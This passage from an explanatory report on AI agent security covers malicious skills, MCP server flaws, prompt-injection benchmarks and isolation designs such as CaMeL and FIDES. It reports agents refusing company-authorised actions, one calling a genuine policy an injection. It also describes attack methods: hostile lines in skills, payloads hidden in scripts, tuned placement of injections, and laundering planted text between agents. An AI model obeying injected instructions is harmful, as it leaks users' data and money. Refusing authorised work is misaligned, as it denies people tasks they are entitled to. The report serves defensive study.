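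In 107 of the careless skills, including some of those that printed secrets, developers had written credentials directly into the files. These are often the developer's own keys, so a leak may harm the developer more than the user. The developer has to cancel the key as well as delete it from the original skill, because Chen and colleagues found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI-assisted programming in the project's history, but without the rate among other skills, it's unclear whether AI tools made the mistake more likely.

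Chen and colleagues' test results support a smaller number than the 466 of 520 skills they say leaked credentials during normal execution. Only 283 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one and qualified because they leaked when the researchers fed them hostile content.

### Flaws in honest MCP servers

An MCP server built without malicious intent can still have flaws that let an attacker in. In November 2026, the security company Alt Security said it had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that developers had fixed the five flaws the company had made public, but that many of those it had reported privately still had no fix.

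One of the five flaws was in Amazon's server for controlling its cloud services. The researchers got past some of its authentication checks and carried out unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon confirmed the flaw on October 27 and told users to upgrade. Three others were in a tool for working with code repositories and could expose source code and login credentials, depending on how a company had installed it. The fifth, in the open-source platform Ruflo, could let an attacker reach a private network under some configurations.

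Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, attributed the flaws mainly to how developers implemented MCP rather than to the protocol itself. That makes them harder to eliminate, because each server needs its own fix, which each user has to install. Attackers may also find such flaws faster than before. Alt Security used an AI testing tool, and one of its researchers said the search took three days after an initial period of human work.

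A company can reduce the risk before any fix arrives. If a server only needs to report on cloud services, its credentials should be read-only, so that someone who gets past its login check can't delete a database. The company can also keep the server off the public internet and block its access to internal systems it doesn't need.

### How well sandboxes and permissions work

There is little evidence on how many malicious skills or MCP servers these controls would stop. Liu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all ran skills in sandboxes to observe attacks, not to prevent them.

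In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in its own use of Claude Code by 84%, because the agent could act freely within set limits. Fewer interruptions may make people more willing to keep a sandbox on. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many tasks it broke.

In the credential study, 68 of the 520 leaking skills sent credentials to servers that attackers controlled. A network sandbox that allowed only the services a skill plausibly needs would probably have blocked most of these, though this is a rough guess. But 394 skills exposed credentials in their output, and neither a file sandbox nor a network sandbox stops a script from printing a key it is allowed to read.

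In the same study, reviewers cleared 907 skills that had shown signs of a leak, because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of what they did. A ban on sending credentials would have disabled these honest skills, which outnumber the 520 that leaked. A useful rule has to consider where each credential is going, which a proxy can check.

A direct test seems feasible because Guo and colleagues already have 3,214 generated malicious skills and records of what each did in a sandbox. Researchers could rerun these skills under restricted permissions, alongside harmless ones, and count how many attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks fail. They would also need to record delays, including the time people spend approving new addresses or repairing skills that the sandbox breaks.

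## Making models resist injected instructions

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do after it accepts a hostile instruction. Developers also try to make the agent refuse the instruction, mainly by training the model to give some sources of text more authority than others and by adding classifiers, separate programs that check what the agent reads or is about to do. Both methods have become much better at stopping hostile text in emails and web pages, according to tests that model makers publish, but hostile instructions in skills are harder to stop.

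### Training a model to rank instructions by source

The instruction hierarchy ranks the text in a model's input, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's requests, then text from tools, files and web pages. Because all of this reaches the model as one sequence, the model has to learn the ranking in training. Developers write examples in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher-ranking one, and reward the model for following the higher one.

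Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A training example can pair this input with two responses, one that summarises the email and one that forwards the inbox. Training then makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way to ignore every instruction in the part of its input marked as data. It also describes Spotlighting, which marks outside text with special delimiters or encodings to help the model recognise it.

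In adversarial training, developers attack the model, usually with an automated tool, collect the successful injections and train the model to resist them. They can repeat this cycle as often as they like, but it trains the model only on attacks that the tool can find.

### Classifiers that inspect inputs and actions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's testing, describes two kinds of classifier. Prompt-injection probes check the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A second classifier checks the model's proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode, now the default permission mode in Claude Code, uses both.

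If a stranger sends a calendar invitation containing an instruction to email them the user's tax return, the probe might flag the invitation. If it doesn't, the second classifier might still block the email. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an instruction that reads like ordinary office work could get past both, and if they missed exactly the same attacks, the second layer would stop no additional ones.

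Registries can also use language models in this role to screen skills before listing them, as the scanners described earlier do.

### Why one bad line in a skill is hard to refuse

An agent can ignore every instruction in an email, but it has to follow the instructions in a skill. Schmotz and colleagues point out that defences such as Spotlighting and Meta SecAlign therefore don't transfer to skills. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help much either, because a malicious skill's useful and hostile instructions come from the same file.

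Their main example is a genuine skill for making presentations, to which they added an instruction to back up each edited file to a central server. Following that instruction is part of the agent's job if the user's company runs the server, but it gives the document away if a stranger does. The wording is the same either way, so the model needs to know who runs the server, and it can't rely on the skill for that information.

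### How Skill-Inject tested this

Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark from 23 skills in areas such as document editing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. They wrote 30 "obvious" injections that no agent should carry out, including one that encrypts the user's files and sends the password to the attacker. Another 41 were context-dependent, like the backup line. They paired the injections with ordinary user tasks, which produced 76 obvious and 126 context-dependent pairs.

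The researchers ran the agents in isolated containers, using each maker's own software (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI). A language model then examined the agent's output, files and command log to judge separately whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the injected instruction.

They tested the context-dependent injections under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no guidance about the action. In the second, a company policy authorised the action, so carrying it out was correct. In the third, a policy prohibited it, so carrying it out was a clear security failure.

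| Model | Injection followed, no policy | Followed when authorised | Followed when prohibited | Obvious injection followed | User's task completed, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | – | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
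| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 46.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | – | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | – | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% | 89.6% |

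The paper reports some of these numbers inconsistently. Its prose gives a range of 41% to 79% for the condition with no policy, but its detailed results, which the table follows, range from 8.6% to 67.6%. Those results also cover 139 context-dependent pairs rather than 126, and 82 obvious ones rather than 76. The broad finding still holds, since every model followed some obviously harmful instructions wherever the paper reports a rate, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed most of them.

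The name "obvious" is slightly misleading, because in some of these attacks the instruction in SKILL.md was only to run a backup or file-checking script, and the harm was in the script. The agents often ran scripts without reading them. Obvious injections succeeded 62.8% of the time through a script and 53.7% as plain text. Context-dependent injections succeeded 71.8% of the time through a script and 53.8% as plain text.

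Adding a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent loads into its system prompt, also helped the attacker, raising the average rate across three models from 38.7% to 52.8%. The position of the hostile line mattered too. GPT-5.2 followed 18.3% of obvious injections in single runs, but 38.9% worked at least once when the researchers tried five positions in the file. The size of this increase is uncertain because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of injections. Changing the user's request made little difference, which helps an attacker who can't know what each user will ask.

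### What resistance cost in legitimate work

Prohibiting the action reduced the attack success rate for ten of the 11 models. The rate at which models completed the user's task rose for seven, stayed the same for two and fell for two. Opus 4.5 had the largest fall, from 96.1% to 85.7%.

The cost appears more clearly when the action was allowed. A model that understood the policies would always carry out the authorised action and never the prohibited one. Its score on the following measure would be 100 percentage points:

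D = (share followed when authorised) − (share followed when prohibited)

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the largest difference, at 29.5 points, but still followed nearly half of the prohibited instructions. GPT-5.2 refused most of the prohibited instructions but also most of the authorised ones, for a difference of 15.1 points. The safer models in this test seem to have tended to refuse extra steps in general, and to have been only a little better than chance at identifying the ones the company wanted.

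Opus 4.5 had a negative difference because it carried out only 1.4% of authorised actions. In one case it created the requested code repository but refused the skill's setup step, and it called the authorising policy itself a prompt injection. The suspicion was reasonable, because the policy arrived in a block of text that demanded compliance and, in the backup example, named the same unfamiliar server as the skill. Schmotz and colleagues tried other wordings, but several did not make Opus 4.5 reliably more willing to carry out authorised actions, and a company with a real backup server would have had the same trouble.

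A model can also look safe because it completes few tasks. Haiku 4.5 followed the fewest injections in the table and completed the fewest tasks. GPT-4, which the researchers also tested, followed even fewer injections and completed even fewer tasks, largely because many of the skills were too long for it to process.

Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem. This is convincing for the condition with no policy, since even a capable model can't deduce who owns a server if nothing in its input reveals it. In the other two conditions, the models had the answer but often ignored it, and better training might fix that, so the conclusion is less convincing there. Model makers have replaced most of these models since February 2026, so the rates are best used as a baseline for newer models.

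### The Gray Swan benchmark

More recent results come from tests of indirect prompt injection, not hostile skills. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions where people try to hijack agents from the leading makers. It selects the winning attacks that work on several models and uses them as a benchmark to test others. Its partners in the benchmark include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

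The version in Anthropic's September system card has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. The agents write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen, and the attacks try to make them leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The attack success rate here is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

Anthropic published the results of an earlier round in July, in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported the Claude models' July results for up to 15 attempts.

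| Model | July, one attempt | July, within 15 | September, one attempt | September, within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% | – | – |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled in two months, although the model was the same. The September version of the test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the increase. A platform owner can therefore compare two models only if both figures come from the same version of the test.

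Gemini 3.7 Flash did best in September among models from other companies, most of which had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic's models, although Anthropic chose what to publish. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models without their prompt-injection probes, while the other companies' public versions may have had extra safeguards switched on. Anthropic also left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it.

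### What more attempts add

The formula given earlier for repeated test sessions of a voice skill, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent attacks succeeds, where p is the chance that a single attack succeeds. For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.2%, so an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The reported figure was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

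The gap is much larger over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time in an earlier Gray Swan test.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
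| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success in each of 100 scenarios, an attacker who tries each one 15 times will succeed at least once in about 14 of them. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but 15 attempts at each will succeed in only that one. Real results fall between these extremes.

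This is good for most users, but in a weak scenario a second or third attack may work nearly every time. An average doesn't show which scenarios are weak, so a platform should ask for results by scenario.

An attacker can also try once on each of many people. If a hostile invitation reached 10,000 agents and had a 0.2% chance of hijacking each one, it would hijack about 20. A rule that blocks repeated attempts against one user wouldn't stop this, because each person would need to receive the invitation only once.

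### Why the rates depend on the task and the attacker

A model's resistance to injected instructions can vary with the kind of work it is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the September benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts was also highest for operating a computer, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

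Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. Anthropic warns about this in its system card and includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from what works. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded with the models' extended thinking switched on.

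| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Earlier Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 seemed to resist injected instructions well until the attacker improved, and then it failed nine times out of ten. The probes cut its failure rate by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. They cut Sonnet 5's failure rate by only about a fifth, perhaps because the few attacks that succeeded against it were also the ones the probes were worst at detecting.

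Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life, since most attackers don't know the exact situation they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. That seems fair for someone emailing strangers, but less so for someone writing a skill, who knows what people will use it for and can practise on the same public agent that the victims run. The attacker would still have to guess the user's files and settings.

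#### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1's coding results mostly reflect the behaviour of an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system sends a request to Opus 4.8 when a separate classifier suspects that it involves cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the earlier Shade, and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. All the successful attacks in the second test were among the requests that Opus 4.8 handled.

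Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in the stronger test, and none of the attacks on them succeeded. The classifier may have removed the most dangerous attacks before they reached Fable 5.1, so this result does not show that the model is immune. The classifier, a safeguard against people misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, also sent many hostile instructions to another model that was more likely to obey them. Anthropic says it is working on this problem.

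The older model made no such difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs it handled and 0.07% of the runs Fable 5.1 handled directly.

#### Browser agents with both layers on

Anthropic's best results are for agents that use a web browser. It built 110 test environments with attacks that professional testers had developed against Opus 4.7, and allowed ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.09% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded against either model, but one succeeded against Fable 5 after the request had gone to Opus 4.8.

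Zero failures in 110 environments is encouraging but doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the environments were a random sample of similar situations, the result would be compatible with failures in up to about 2.7% of them. The attacks were also fixed in advance. In July, according to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios, so the 2.09% success rate in September suggests how much a new set of attacks can change the result.

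### FrontierBreach and the newest models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers several models that came out after those tests. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, took professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and used an automated process to add attacks based on real ones its researchers had seen. In one task, the agent has to analyse a portfolio of bonds and recommend a trading strategy. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as data theft or the installation of ransomware.

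| Model | Attack success rate, share of test cases | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for the first three models overlap, so their order could easily change in another test. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is harder to explain by chance. OpenAI's models also improved clearly between generations, from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

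These figures look worse for Claude than the Gray Swan results do. Opus 5 appears in both, with 10.0% here and 4.8% within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's September results. The tasks, attacks and scoring all differ, and PromptArmor set out to build a test that would succeed against the newest models. It also has a commercial reason to show that agents are vulnerable. The results are still useful for comparing models, but less so for estimating how often a company's own agent would fail. All the models ran at medium effort, which limits how much they reason, and a company might use a different setting.

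### When training on more attacks helps less

Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that training a model on a larger collection of attacks can give a worse result, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

The researchers used two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on.

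The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest hijack rate was 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks), compared with 27.5% (11 of 40) for the other copy. The tasks were chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, and with only 40, some of the difference could be due to chance. But the researchers found the same pattern in three of four set-ups. They compared trained agents with each other, so the finding doesn't mean that training made an agent weaker than before.

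They attribute this to attack tools repeating themselves. Once a tool fools the agent by saying the user's task is already finished, it repeats the trick on task after task. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured wording, so a tool could pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model then learned to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks. A vendor's count of successful attacks used in training is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the vendor also says how many techniques those attacks represent.

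The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. The check is meant to prevent a side effect of ordinary training, where an agent learns to abandon the user's task whenever something looks suspicious.

On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, standard attacks against PIPETTE-trained agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks without injections, up from 61.86% before training.

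Checking each action against the user's request suits emails and web pages, where a hostile instruction usually has nothing to do with what the user wanted. The check would be harder to apply to skills, because an agent that refused every step the user didn't mention, such as making a backup when asked for a presentation, would refuse much of what honest skills are for.

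## Keeping untrusted text out of the agent's plan

Training and classifiers reduce the chance that a model obeys a hostile email, but some attacks will still succeed. Other designs assume that an attacker can fool any model that reads outside text. They keep that text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, and use ordinary software to check each action against fixed rules. This works well for emails and web pages but is much harder to apply to malicious skills.

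### Two models and an interpreter

Willison proposed the two-model pattern in April 2023. A planner model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it is never given outside text. That text goes to a separate reader model, which can't call tools. Ordinary software saves the reader's output under a name such as "summary 1", which the planner can use to have the output displayed or sent without receiving its contents.

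Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a gap in this pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader has to find the address, but if an attacker has added instructions to the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the planner's original steps and sends the document to the attacker.

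The researchers built CaMeL to close this gap. Its planner writes the steps as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. These checks don't use a language model, so injected instructions can't override them.

### Paying an invoice

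Suppose a user selects an email from a supplier and types "pay the invoice in this email". The planner sees those words and a list of tools, but not the email. It might write:

```
email = get_selected_email()
bill = ask_reader("Find the account number and amount due", email)
send_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the email and marks the contents as untrusted, because an outsider wrote them.
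2. It passes the email to the reader, which returns an account number and an amount. Both values inherit the untrusted mark.
3. It checks the payment policy. In this example, the company allows payments to accounts on its list of known suppliers and requires the user's approval for any other. The supplier is on the list, so the payment goes through.

An attacker who can change the email could try several things:

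| Change to the email | Result |
|---|---|
| An added order to forward the inbox to a stranger | No effect, because the program has no step that sends email |
| The attacker's account number in place of the supplier's | The interpreter holds the payment for approval, because the account isn't on the list |
| A false amount, owed to the real supplier | The agent pays it, unless the policy also covers amounts |
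| An added order to report that nothing is due | The reader may return zero, and the supplier goes unpaid |

CaMeL's fixed program stops the forwarding, but CaMeL needs a policy to stop the payment to the attacker. Without one, it would have the same gap as the two-model pattern.

A false amount is difficult to block because the agent can find the amount only in the email. A policy that banned untrusted amounts would make the task impossible. The company could instead set a spending limit or compare the amount with its own purchase order. It would need such a check anyway, since a dishonest supplier can overcharge without injecting any instructions.

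Information can also leak without a forbidden tool call. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a program that contacts a website a secret number of times, so the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it gives no protection if someone tricks the user into pasting a hostile instruction.

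### CaMeL's results and costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. Testers plant instructions, such as an order to send someone a link, in the data that the agent reads. AgentDojo then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

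CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but that prompt injection in general remains unsolved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL gave much better security on the benchmark than Spotlighting or removing unneeded tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this later paper.

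In mid-2025, Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate at 67% and said many of the failures came from treating all untrusted data as equally risky. The rate is probably higher with current models, which are better at writing the programs CaMeL needs.

Using two models also adds expense and delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at the speeds of the time. The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so a smaller model could do it. Willison notes that this model could run on the user's computer, which would keep private emails away from the company that provides the planner.

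### Simpler patterns

Many agents don't need a full interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to limit what untrusted text can do, though each makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
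| Fixed plan | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content that a planned call sends |
| Separate readers | One isolated model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Make the reader give the wrong answer about that document |
| Two models | The planner handles the reader's output without seeing it | Change that output, including an address or amount |
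| Program | The planner writes code that calls tools and readers | Change the data that the code passes on |

For example, if a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, a fixed plan would have one step to read the calendar and another to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the message.

An agent collecting this month's invoices could send each file to a separate reader. Injected instructions in one file could then make its reader misclassify that file as an invoice, but couldn't affect how the agent treats the other files. An attacker could achieve the same result by submitting a fake invoice, so the injection gains them little.

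An action selector is the safest of these for a help desk that only needs to link customers to the right page. The selector couldn't pay the invoice, because it would never receive the amount.

### FIDES and information-flow tracking

CaMeL is one example of information-flow tracking, which means labelling data and using the labels to decide where the data may go. Microsoft researchers developed another system, FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If R(d) is the set of people allowed to read document d, a summary of two documents has the readers

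R(summary) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂)

If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla the other, only Ben may read the summary.

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while a FIDES planner can choose its next step after receiving a limited answer from the reader. For example, if the user wants to schedule any meeting requested in recent emails, the planner can restrict the reader to a yes or no answer about whether the emails contain such a request. This one-bit answer is too small to hold a new instruction, but an attacker can still make it wrong.

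Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They corrected the attack counts by hand because the benchmark had misjudged some cases.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
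| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack, with or without the rest of FIDES. The other parts raised the share of tasks completed under those policies by about 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. But the FIDES agent with GPT-4o still completed only about half the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

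The security result also depended on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know that, and one wrong label could let an attack through.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, describes two related systems. NeuroTaint follows untrusted data through both language models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

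### When one agent calls another

Companies increasingly have one agent divide a job among several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that running CaMeL separately in each agent leaves a security gap between the agents.

In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. CaMeL worked as designed in both agents, and neither planner read the instruction. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as its user's, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data.

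Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the receiving planner reads only the instructions. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool's output. Data keeps its labels when it moves between agents.

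To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues created the MultiAgentDojo benchmark by dividing AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. The attack success rate is the share of those tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
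| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from using CaMeL in each agent. Multi-CaMeL stopped the few attacks that still succeeded, all of them boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to show how much CaMeL would help the newest models. Zero successful attacks in 949 tasks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

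The researchers used another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, to measure how much multi-CaMeL reduces task completion. In this benchmark, agents answer questions about industrial equipment. On average, the completion rate with multi-CaMeL was 3.2 percentage points lower than with CaMeL running in each agent, which was itself 21.6 points lower than with no CaMeL. The total drop was therefore about 25 points on average, but about 14 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

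Most failures happened because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. For example, if a search returned nothing, an ordinary agent could try another source, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already included that step.

The tests used no security policies, so they measured only whether attackers could add steps to the plan. In the invoice example, the tested version would have paid the attacker's account. The interpreter also has a known flaw that can make it mark a value as trusted when untrusted text determined it. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value stays "no" and the interpreter still marks it as trusted.

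Other defences for groups of agents rely partly on detection. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) reduced the success rate of injections against a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2% by combining signed messages, filtering, restricted tools and monitoring. This result can't be compared directly with multi-CaMeL's because the tests differ too much.

### What a product would need

These designs need more preparation than a classifier does. CaMeL's planner has to know the format of each tool's output before it sees any, so developers have to document those formats. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent rules, and suggest sorting actions by risk. For example, the agent could read a calendar after a basic check but would need strong approval for a bank transfer.

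In July 2025, Tallam and Miller still described CaMeL as an academic prototype. Anyone can now experiment with the approach using Microsoft's FIDES tutorial or the multi-CaMeL code from Peters-Gill and colleagues. Neither is a finished product with policies ready for a company's own tools.

### Why a malicious skill ends up inside the plan

CaMeL protects the planner by keeping outside text away from it, but this doesn't work for skills. If the planner reads SKILL.md, the skill's author influences the program the planner writes. If only the reader model gets the file, the planner lacks the procedure the user installed the skill for.

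Suppose the user has installed an invoice skill that contains an extra instruction to send a copy of each invoice to an "archive" address. A planner that trusts the skill would include that step. The address would come from the planner's own program rather than from an email, so the interpreter might mark it as trusted. A policy that relied on that mark would allow the copy, though one with a fixed list of approved addresses would stop it.

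Several banking tasks in AgentDojo have the same problem, because the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions, such as scheduling a payment, because the file was untrusted, and the same rule would block legitimate skills.

Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and CaMeL's planner also relies on them. A poisoned description from an MCP server, like the one in Invariant Labs' experiment, would therefore reach the planner directly.

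Scripts can also bypass the interpreter. If a plan runs a skill's script, the interpreter handles it as a single call and can't track what the script does with the data, so the script needs a sandbox to limit its access.

None of these studies tested CaMeL on malicious skills. A company could let the planner read only skills that its own staff have reviewed and pinned. CaMeL would then protect against hostile emails that those skills process, but the reviewers would still have to catch hostile instructions in the skills themselves.

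### Rules that the skill can't loosen

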